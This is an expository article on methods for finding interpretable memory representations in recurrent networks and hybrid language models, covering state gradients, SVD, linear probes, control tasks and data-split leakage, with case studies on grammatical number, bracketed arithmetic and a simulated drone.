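# Methods for finding interpretable memory representations in recurrent neural networks

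## What a recurrent network remembers and what counts as finding it

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as words, letters or slices of audio, one element at a time. It carries a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. After the network has processed an element, that element can affect later outputs only through the state. Saying that the network "remembers" an input means that its current state still depends on that input.

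Training a recurrent network does not assign a meaning to any of the numbers in its state. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, studied a small language model with 256 such numbers in its main memory. Methods for finding interpretable memory representations try to describe what patterns in these numbers mean, for example that a quotation is still open or that the subject of the sentence was plural.

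Grammatical number is a convenient running example. Suppose a language model, a network that learns to predict the next word, is given "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" and should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The nearest noun is singular, but the verb must agree with "keys", which came five words before "cabinet". If the network reliably gets such sentences right, its state after "cabinet" must carry some trace of the plural subject. The problem is to locate that trace and to define what counts as locating it.

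### How the state changes at each step

The network first turns each input word into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for the word. The simplest rule for combining the embedding with the old state goes back to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, fed the pattern on a network's hidden units back into those units at the next step, which gave the network a dynamic memory. With eₜ for the embedding at step t and hₜ for the state, the update is:

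hₜ = tanh(W eₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

W and U are weight matrices and b is a vector, all learned in training. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The old state passes through U and tanh at every step, which tends to gradually erase a memory. If the state is one number and U is 0.5, the effect of a small change in the state shrinks by at least half per step, so less than a millionth of it is left after twenty steps.

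The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, gives the memory an easier path. It carries two vectors, a cell state cₜ and a hidden state hₜ, and it controls them with three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes each gate from the current embedding and the previous hidden state, much as in Elman's rule but with separate weights and a squeezing function that runs from 0 to 1. It also computes a candidate c̃ₜ, the new material it could store, by Elman's rule itself. Then:

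cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of each old cell value survives, the input gate iₜ sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. If a forget gate stays at 0.95, a stored value keeps about 36 per cent of its size after twenty steps. The network makes predictions from the hidden state, so a cell can store a value for many steps with the output gate nearly closed, then pass it to the hidden state when it is needed. Claims about what an LSTM remembers therefore have to specify whether they are based on the cell state or the hidden state.

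The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler, with one state vector and two gates. Its update gate zₜ blends the old state with a candidate h̃ₜ, hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ, and its reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. In *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models* (2020), a follow-up to the 2018 paper, Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq point out that this blend forces a GRU to forget something whenever it adds something, while an LSTM can do either independently.

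### Recurrent memory in current language models

For some years recurrent networks seemed mainly of historical interest, as most large language models came to rely on attention, which stores an entry for every past token (a word or piece of a word) and retrieves from those entries as needed. This store grows with the text, and the need to limit that growth has brought recurrence back. Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 are hybrids that combine attention with a recurrent state of fixed size. In the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), 24 of the 32 layers are recurrent. Their state contains about 12.6 million numbers, and the attention store becomes larger than this after about 768 tokens. The newer Qwen3.8-27B keeps the same ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer, and Kimi K3 also has recurrent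 layers, as *PrefixChain* (2026) describes. These layers overwrite their state in place, so the earlier states cannot be recovered from the final state alone.

The state in such models consists of matrices with their own update rules, but the models closely resemble older recurrent networks. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes LSTMs and the newer recurrent layers as systems that compress history into an evolving state and may lose fine detail over long stretches. Which details they lose is again an open question, now about systems in wide use.

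### From single units to directions

Researchers first examined the network's state directly. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained an Elman network on strings from a small artificial grammar. When they grouped the hidden patterns by similarity, the groups reflected the whole path the network had taken through the grammar, to the extent that the path mattered for prediction. Later researchers inspected individual units. Karpathy and colleagues (2015) found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this work among the forerunners of today's interpretability research.

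Most units were harder to interpret. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a tool that grouped units and words by how strongly the units responded to the words. They found that information was spread widely, with a typical word changing almost every unit and a typical unit responding to a whole set of words. If a network represents "plural" as a slight shift across two hundred units, examining a single unit won't reveal it.

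Researchers therefore turned to directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of states or embeddings, and a state's position along it is the sum of the state's numbers, weighted by the vector's entries. For example, the state (1, 2) has position 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions, and it suits properties that need more than one number, such as which of several topics a text is about.

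The best-known evidence that properties lie along directions comes from the embeddings of a recurrent language model, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Verwimp and colleagues similarly defined grammatical number as the average embedding of singular nouns minus the average embedding of plural ones. These directions are in the embedding space. If the trace that "keys" leaves in the network's state also lies along a direction, it is a different direction in a different space, and much of the work consists of connecting the two directions.

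*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that every property a network uses has its own direction, from a weak form, that some do. The strong form is false. One counterexample is a GRU that stores a token's position in a way no fixed direction captures. Such counterexamples don't refute the weak form, but it gives little reason to expect that the next property one studies will have a direction. Even word arithmetic works inconsistently. One popular set of embeddings solved 75 per cent of the analogies on one test and under 30 per cent on a larger one. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right. It is useful because directions are easy to find, measure and alter.

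### Gradients and the singular value decomposition

The gradient of a network's state with respect to an earlier input measures how sensitive the state is to small changes in that input's embedding. The delay τ is the number of steps between the input and the state. In Verwimp and colleagues' example, "the cat lies on the mat", a network that is processing "mat" has "mat" itself at delay 0, "the" at delay 1 and "on" at delay 2. The gradient is a matrix G with one row for each number in the state and one column for each number in the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the state changes when only one number in the embedding changes. Software computes these rates by calculus, without actually changing the embedding. For a small change Δe in the embedding, the state changes by approximately G Δe.

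Suppose both embedding and state have just two numbers, and G is:

| | embedding number 1 | embedding number 2 |
|---|---|---|
| state number 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| state number 2 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

This network passes on one combination of the two embedding numbers at full strength and has nearly dropped the other, although both numbers seem to matter when the entries are read one by one. A small step in the embedding along (0.6, 0.8) moves the state by the same length along (1, 0). An equal step along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the first, moves the state only a tenth as far, along (0, 1), because the contributions of the two large entries cancel. If singular and plural nouns happened to differ along (0.6, 0.8), a small shift in grammatical number would still show up in the state at this delay.

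The singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds such combinations for any matrix. It rewrites G as a sum:

G = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is the output direction it leads to, and each σ, called a singular value, is the strength of the link. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. In the example, v₁ is (0.6, 0.8), u₁ is (1, 0), σ₁ is 1 and σ₂ is 0.1. No input direction has a stronger effect than v₁. In Verwimp and colleagues' model, which has 64 numbers in the embedding and 256 in the cell state, the decomposition yields 64 such links, ranked by strength but not labelled by meaning.

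### Decodable, influential, used

Saying that the network "knows" the subject was plural combines three claims that need different evidence.

Grammatical number is decodable if one can predict it from the network's state. To test this, one records states from many sentences, labels each state singular or plural, trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label, and checks its predictions on new sentences. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) did something similar for letters in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, training a set of decoders to recover earlier inputs from the states of LSTMs and GRUs.

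The grammatical number of "keys" is influential if a small change to the word's embedding, in the singular–plural direction, would change the network's state after "cabinet". A gradient measures this effect without a classifier.

The network uses grammatical number if the information about number in its state affects its later outputs. To test this, researchers change the state so that it carries "singular" instead of "plural", keep the rest of the state the same as far as possible, and check whether the prediction moves from "are" towards "is".

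Even in very small systems, information about an earlier word can be decodable from the state when the gradient shows almost no influence from that word. Suppose a unit settles at tanh(5), or 0.9999, after a plural subject and at −0.9999 after a singular one. A probe could use this unit to tell plural from singular perfectly. But the slope of tanh at that point is about 0.0002, so a small change to the embedding of "keys" barely changes the unit, and the gradient is close to zero. Replacing "keys" with "key" would flip the unit's sign, but the gradient measures only the effect of small changes. A word can also influence the state without being decodable from it. The same small change to an embedding may push the state one way in one sentence and another way in the next, leaving no consistent pattern for a simple probe to learn.

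In trained networks too, what a probe can decode can differ from what the network uses. The clearest evidence comes from vision models without recurrence, so it is a reason for caution about recurrent networks more than a measurement of them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in models that count objects in images, probes recovered the count well from certain final-layer activations, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations flipped the answer even where probes recovered little.

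The best evidence that current language models use information in their recurrent states comes from Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 a text to read, then kept only the attention store or only the recurrent state before asking a question. With the recurrent state alone, the models never retrieved a specific item from the text, but they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy at answering in a language the text had asked for. With the attention store alone, that accuracy fell to about 1 per cent. Some of this drop could come from the mismatch created by wiping one store and keeping the other, so they also paired the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer took its facts from the first text and its language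 from the second. The models therefore draw the requested language from the recurrent state and use it when they answer. Afendulev and colleagues trained no probes, so their results don't show what else could be decoded from that state or which directions in it represent the language.

### With labels and without

The best way to start examining a state depends mostly on whether researchers already know what they are looking for. If they know the property and have labelled examples, such as singular and plural nouns in a corpus annotated by linguists, a probe is the natural tool because it tests for a specific property.

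Often there is no such list of properties, or no good way to label them. Verwimp and colleagues made this the main argument for their gradient method in 2020. A classifier, they argued, requires the analyst to know the properties and have the labels, but the network may retain things that nobody thought to check or that labels capture badly. Another experiment by Afendulev and colleagues shows how easily this happens. They gave the models a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether it had included "sleep", which it had not. Relying only on the recurrent state, the models often answered yes. The state had kept something like the general topic and lost the individual words. An analyst who trained one probe per word to detect whether that word had appeared would have been testing for the wrong thing, with little reason to suspect it.

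When the property is unknown, the method has to find the directions itself, as the SVD does when it ranks input directions by their effect on the state. This approach assumes that memory lies along directions and that a large effect on the state indicates an important memory. It also produces vectors without names, whereas a probe starts with a named property such as "plural". Someone still has to work out what each vector represents, and researchers often use labels to do so. Verwimp and colleagues, for example, used annotated word classes to interpret the directions their decomposition had found.

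## Training a probe for a property you can label

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probe" for a tool that shows what information each layer of a network makes available. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) developed a similar method for recurrent networks, called "diagnostic classifiers". Barez and colleagues now count probes among the most widely used tools for interpreting networks.

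*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network and its training data. A poor choice of probe or data can produce a high score that has little to do with what the network stores in memory.

### From a hypothesis to a score

Training a probe starts with a hypothesis that gives the property a value at every time step. One such hypothesis is "From the subject to the verb, the state carries the subject's grammatical number." In "The keys to the old wooden cabinet", every state from "keys" to "cabinet" then gets the label "plural". "The network remembers the subject" is too vague because it doesn't determine a label for each state.

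Other properties change from word to word. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) labelled each word with the number of grammatical phrases still open at that point. Labels can also describe what happens later. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied an agent that plays this box-pushing puzzle. It labelled each square of the board with the direction in which the agent would next leave it, to test whether the network's state contained a plan.

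A label may correlate with a simpler property. Later words tend to have more open phrases, or greater depth, so a probe could predict depth well by detecting only how far into the sentence the network has read. To control for this, Lakretz and colleagues chose 4,033 word positions so that every depth from 3 to 8 was equally common at every position from the 7th word to the 12th. Their probe still explained 85 per cent of the variation in depth.

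Next, the researcher runs the trained network over the sentences and saves its state after each word. The network's weights stay frozen, since further training could teach it the property being tested. The input also has to be in the format the network normally receives. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that accidentally inserted the start-of-text marker twice. With the extra marker, a probe on one language model did no better than chance. Removing it changed both the probe's score and the choice of layer.

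An LSTM has two states and three gates per layer, so a two-layer network produces ten vectors per word that could be saved for probing. The cell state and the hidden state are the natural candidates for memory. Hupkes and colleagues explain that gates are harder to probe because their values affect the network only after a multiplication and a non-linear function. A linear probe may miss information in a gate, while a more complex probe may find features that the network never uses.

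Researchers often train a probe on every layer and report the best score. This slightly overstates accuracy, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoided the problem by choosing the layer on two thirds of the data and scoring it on the rest. Reporting the best score across all layers would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

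The usual linear probe for a property with two values is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The vector h is the state, p is the predicted probability of "plural", and the probe learns w and b. The product w · h weights the state's numbers by the entries of w, so w defines a direction. For example, a probe might learn w = (3, 4), which is five times the direction (0.6, 0.8), and b = −10. For the state (1, 2), w · h + b is then 3 + 8 − 10 = 1, and p is 0.73. This probe predicts "plural" for every state whose position along the direction is above 2.

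Training chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over the labelled states, where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The sum penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The last term penalises large weights, which helps when the state has hundreds of numbers and there are few sentences. A property with more than two values needs one weight vector per value. For a property that is itself a number, such as phrase depth, the probe predicts w · h + b directly. With the same penalty on large weights, this is called ridge regression.

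A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer between the state and the prediction. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, compared linear and non-linear probes on a network that restored missing word endings in Basque. The probes had to predict whether the verb nearest to a word was grammatically linked to it. In sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), the linear probe was right 67.7 per cent of the time and the non-linear probe 74.7 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for always giving the more common answer.

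The gap was wider where the network had restored the wrong ending, with the linear probe scoring 56.2 per cent and the non-linear one 69.3. Either the state still held the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't capture, or the non-linear probe's hidden layer computed some of it. Researchers use control tasks to distinguish these explanations. Hupkes and colleagues preferred linear probes because they thought a probe should read out a result rather than compute it. Belinkov also reports the opposite argument, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is there. Both positions make sense for different purposes, and the linear probe is the one to use for finding a direction.

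### Keeping sequences apart

Each state is partly a copy of the one before, so neighbouring states in a sentence are very similar. If a researcher pools all the states and splits them at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training examples, and the probe can do well by recognising the sentence. Putting each whole sentence in either the training set or the test set prevents this.

Researchers who decode brain signals face the same problem. *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* recommends keeping all samples from one recording trial together when splitting the data, because samples taken close together in time are highly correlated. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* found that testing on one held-out sample at a time overestimated performance by up to 43 per cent across a set of brain-imaging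 studies. Probes on language models need the same care. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) kept all of a model's attempts at one problem on the same side of the split.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used examples that came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. After a random split, many test examples had their partner in the training set, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Putting both members of each pair in the same set raised it to 0.56.

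Even splitting the data by sentence may not be enough. If "keys" appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn to associate that word with "plural" without finding anything that holds for plurals in general. *Character Information in Language Models* split its data by word, perhaps for this reason, so its probes were always tested on words they had not seen in training.

### Choosing between two strategies for arithmetic

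Hupkes and colleagues used probes to find out how a network solves a problem. They trained 20 GRUs, each with only 15 units, to work out bracketed sums such as (10 − (5 + 3)), reading one number, sign or bracket at a time. Most of the GRUs learned the task and could handle expressions longer than any in training, though their errors grew with length. The longest test expressions had nine numbers and 33 symbols.

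Two procedures would give the right answers. A recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and sets unfinished results aside until the bracket closes. A cumulative procedure adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It doesn't need to store unfinished results, but it must track earlier signs, because a minus in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside.

Since both procedures end with the same answer, the network's final output can't reveal which one it follows. Partway through, however, they require different memory contents. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), they give:

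| After reading | Recursive: result in current bracket | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: sign applied to this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | + |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | − |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | + |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | − |
| last bracket | −1 | −1 | |

Each column supplies the labels for one linear probe. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, predictions of the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the correct values, but predictions of the recursive results had a correlation of only 0.52. A third probe predicted the current sign with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers, and with 93 per cent accuracy for expressions of nine.

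This is good evidence that the network keeps something like a running total. The two procedures agree at the start and end of every expression, so a probe could predict the recursive results with some success even from a state that held only the running total. The 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that the network is also partly recursive.

The match was imperfect, though. The probes for the cumulative procedure did very well on expressions that nest to the left, such as (((1 − 2) − 3) − 4), and poorly on those that nest to the right, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). The procedure doesn't explain this difference, since it needs its store of earlier signs only for nesting to the left. The GRUs also made much larger errors on right-nested expressions, so the probes and the network did poorly on the same inputs. The predicted totals also drifted a little at every symbol, whereas the procedure's total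 stays fixed until a new number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network follows the cumulative procedure only roughly. A third procedure might fit better, but probes can only be used to compare procedures that someone has already specified.

Inspecting individual units had suggested the same result. Two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the sign flipped, but one of them had almost no effect on the answer. The probes combined all the units and gave a numerical measure of the fit.

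### Where and when an LSTM stores grammatical number

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a full-sized language model, a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They took 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, recorded all ten vectors at each word, and labelled every vector by whether the main verb was singular or plural. They trained a separate probe for each component.

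They tested the probes on two groups of sentences. In one, the model had given the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect form. In the other, it had preferred the incorrect form. Many of the sentences contained an attractor, a noun between subject and verb with the opposite number, like "cabinet" after "keys". Guessing would be right half the time. The average accuracies over all words were:

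| Component | Lower layer, model right | Lower layer, model wrong | Upper layer, model right | Upper layer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cell state | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Number is easiest to decode from the upper layer, which feeds the model's predictions directly. Given the drop from 0.91 to 0.65 in the upper cell state, much of the model's error must come from how it stores or keeps the number. If the model had stored the number properly and then failed to use it, the probe would have done equally well on both groups.

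The probe's accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb, and lower in between, even when the model went on to pick the right verb. Perhaps the model carried the subject's grammatical number across the words in between in a different form, which a single probe trained on all the words at once captured badly.

To check, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each time step and tested it on every other step. They borrowed this method from neuroscience, which still uses it. For example, *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands* fits a decoder to neural activity at one moment and tests it at all the others. The results form a square table called a temporal generalisation matrix, with the training step along one side and the test step along the other. If the network stored "plural" along the same direction throughout,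 accuracy would be high everywhere. If the direction kept changing, accuracy would be high only on the diagonal, where the training and test steps are the same.

The matrix for the upper cell state showed neither pattern. In the test sentences, the subject came at step 0, the attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. When the model was right, probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other steps, while those trained at steps 1 to 5 worked about equally well across the middle of the sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the model stores number in at least two forms, a short-term "surface" form around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" form for the words that follow. The probe from step 4 worked best across all the steps.

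For sentences the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at steps 0 and 1, before any attractor had appeared, and it fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the state no longer contained the information. But if that were so, a probe with two possible answers would be right about half the time. More likely, the attractor's number had replaced the subject's.

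Lakretz and colleagues studied the same LSTM, and their results support this explanation. They trained a probe on the states at the subject and tested it at later words, using sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". When they left out two particular units, the probe's score fell to almost zero around "cars" (chance is 0.5), meaning it almost always gave the number of the newest noun. Probes trained on either of the two units alone kept a high score throughout.

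One of these units handles singular subjects and the other plural ones. When Lakretz and colleagues set the plural unit to zero, the model's accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92 to 48 per cent. The model thus has a code for number that is spread across many units and overwritten by each new noun, and a protected code in two units that lasts until the verb. The protected code is a plausible basis for the "deep" form. It is also an exception to the rule that single units reveal little. Probes on the full state had not indicated that so few units were involved.

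### Using a probe to change the state

Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information their probes had decoded by changing its internal states. They stopped the model after it had read the subject and applied their probes to the hidden and cell states of both layers. They compared each prediction with the correct label, calculated a small change to the state that would reduce the probe's error, and made that change. They then let the model read the rest of the sentence as usual.

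In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the intervention it scored "suggests" clearly higher, while its scores for the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed. Across the original test sentences, the share in which the model scored the right verb form higher rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent. On nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the original ones, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent.

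The first gain is only about three more correct sentences, out of 41 original ones. The gain on the 369 nonsense sentences is stronger evidence, at about 18 more correct. The nonsense sentences are also a cleaner test, because their meaning gives no clue to the verb.

The change also lasted, with probes at later words becoming more accurate, including those on gates that nobody had altered. This suggests that the probes had detected information the model carries forward and uses, not just a pattern that happened to match the labels. However, this is not a practical way to repair a language model, because the researchers had to know the right answer for each sentence before they could push the state towards it.

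### Probes for past inputs

Researchers have to name a property such as number before they can probe for it. A more basic question is which inputs the network retains, and for how long. To answer it, researchers train a separate probe for each delay τ to predict the input at step t − τ from the state at step t. The inputs serve as labels, so no annotation is necessary.

The mathematics is clearest for echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed, usually random, connections and a trained linear output. In the standard test, as *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) describes it, the input is a series of independent random numbers, and linear regression tries to recover the number from τ steps ago. If the input has mean 0 and variance 1, then, as *Memory Uncertainty Relation and Harmonic Memory in Random Recurrent Networks* (2026) sets out, the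 best weights are:

u_τ = C⁻¹ p_τ

C is the covariance matrix of the units, and p_τ lists each unit's covariance with the input τ steps back. The score ranges from 0 (no recall) to 1 (perfect recall).

The network's linear memory capacity is the sum of the scores over all delays. *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) cites a result by Herbert Jaeger that this total cannot exceed the number of units. A network with 100 units can therefore recall at most 100 past inputs perfectly, or more of them partially. The limit applies only to what a linear probe can recover. A network with non-linear units may use some of this capacity to store combinations of past inputs instead.

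For their letter-reading networks, Koppula and colleagues used a separate non-linear decoder for each delay and each layer, and called the table of accuracies a "memory signature". Recall improved markedly as the state grew from 80 numbers to 640. In a four-layer language model, recall worsened with each successive layer. Doubling the depth of the decoders for the top two layers recovered less than 5 per cent, which suggests that weak decoders were not the main cause of the decline.

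How well a model predicts something is also a poor guide to how long it will remember it. A GRU trained on Shakespeare was poor at predicting when a "q" would come but remembered it comparatively well afterwards, whereas it was better at predicting "y" than at remembering it.

Researchers can also train a single decoder to rebuild the whole text. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, did this for Mamba, a family of language models with a recurrent state of fixed size. They froze the original model, used its final state as the starting state of a second copy, and trained that copy to reproduce the original text.

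With the smallest model (130 million parameters), the rebuilt text scored 98.6 out of 100 for overlap with the original at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 tokens and 66.6 at 256. The decoder did worst on numbers, and in news text it left out 50.8 per cent of them with the smallest model and 22.7 per cent with one of 1.4 billion parameters. For sequences of random numbers, the smallest model's score at 256 tokens was 0.5.

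Hossain and colleagues link this to training data. In a sample of Mamba's training text, each distinct number appeared only 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder's mistakes can look like forgetting. Its correct predictions can also look like memory, since a decoder that is itself a language model can often predict a missing "the" from the surrounding words, but can't predict a missing "42". Some of the gap between numbers and common words may therefore come from the decoder's predictions rather than the contents of the state.

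### A drone's memory of its flight

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) used probes to follow memory over time and then to examine how it breaks down. They trained an LSTM with 64 units to steer a simulated drone past ten other aircraft. The network needed a memory because the destination was visible for only half a second (five time steps) at a time, then hidden for four seconds (40 steps). A version without memory reached the destination in about 10 per cent of flights, even with just three other aircraft.

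Conrad and colleagues trained ridge regression probes on the hidden state in 250 simulated flights and tested them on 250 others. They rescaled each target to a common scale and scored the probes as

D = 1 − RMSE²

RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. A perfect probe has D = 1, and one that always predicts the average has D close to 0. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for the drone's current position and 0.72 for the current distance to the nearest aircraft. They scored between 0.72 and 0.84 for the values of these quantities 10 steps earlier, and between 0.55 and 0.64 for the values 30 steps earlier.

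Conrad and colleagues describe this as a gradually fading memory, but part of it may not be memory. The drone flies at 1.5 metres per second in an area 20 metres wide, so 10 steps earlier it was at most 1.5 metres from where it is now. A probe could get close to the old position by decoding the present one. Tests on echo state networks avoid this problem by using independent random inputs, so the present input carries no information about earlier ones. In a real flight or a real sentence, the past and the present are related, so a high score at a long delay is weaker evidence of memory.

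The study's main experiment offers better evidence. It compared pairs of flights that were identical except that an outside controller took over the drone for one or two seconds in one of them. During that time, the network kept updating its state but did not control the drone. After the network regained control, the probes usually did worse on the interrupted flights than on the undisturbed ones, most consistently for past quantities and for the network's own next action.

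A lower score could mean that the state had lost information, or only that it now held the information in a different form, which probes trained on undisturbed flights would miss. Conrad and colleagues tried to correct for such changes in form, but a gap remained. Among the quarter of flights with the smallest gap, 39 per cent failed although their undisturbed twin had succeeded, compared with 54 per cent among the quarter with the largest gap.

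To separate the effect of the state from that of the drone's changed position, they copied the hidden and cell states from a disturbed flight into the matching undisturbed flight, leaving the drone's position and current observations unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6 per cent, so the altered state alone was enough to cause some accidents. But because they replaced the whole state at once, the experiment can't show whether the quantities the probes decoded were responsible for the increase.

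## What a probe's score shows and what it leaves out

A probe can score 90 per cent without finding any information in the network. If nine in ten test sentences have a singular subject, a classifier that always answers "singular" does just as well. A probe's score is evidence that the network represents the subject's number only if it beats this majority-class baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) averages the accuracies on the two possible answers, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50 per cent.

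For language, the majority class is a weak baseline, because the current word alone is often enough to predict the label. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave each word the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) it had most often in the training data, and this was right 89.9 per cent of the time. They also probed untrained LSTMs, which still had their random starting weights, and got 93.8 per cent, about three points below the best trained language model. For a finer set of 1,327 grammatical categories, this gap was about eight points.

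An untrained network does so well because it carries its past inputs forward, as an echo state network does. When Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from the network's state, the untrained networks beat all the trained ones. With tens of thousands of labelled sentences, a probe can apparently identify those words and memorise which combinations go with which tags, but with 1 per cent of the labels it can't. In that case the untrained network scored 74.5 per cent and the trained one 94.8. An untrained network of the same shape is therefore an essential baseline, and the comparison is more informative when repeated with few labels.

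The best trained model here, like several networks discussed below, was bidirectional, with one LSTM reading forwards and another backwards. The combined states of such models reflect later words as well as earlier ones, so these results are better evidence about probes than about memory.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They studied ELMo, a language model with two layers of bidirectional LSTMs. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cabinet" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can get such labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined:

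selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For part of speech on ELMo's first layer, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it can learn an arbitrary labelling almost as well as the true one. Shrinking its hidden layer makes arbitrary labels harder to learn and hardly lowers its score on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

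Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first and barely more than the 96.3 per cent they scored on an untrained network. But their selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely on something closer to part of speech.

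Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the way to check a probe, but others have criticised the method. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that nothing can solve the control task better than a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the network's own representations contribute nothing to the control score.

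These are good reasons not to treat selectivity as an absolute measure, but it remains useful for comparing probes on the same states. If no word appears in both the training and test data, memorising labels can't raise a probe's test score, so the split serves the same purpose as the control task.

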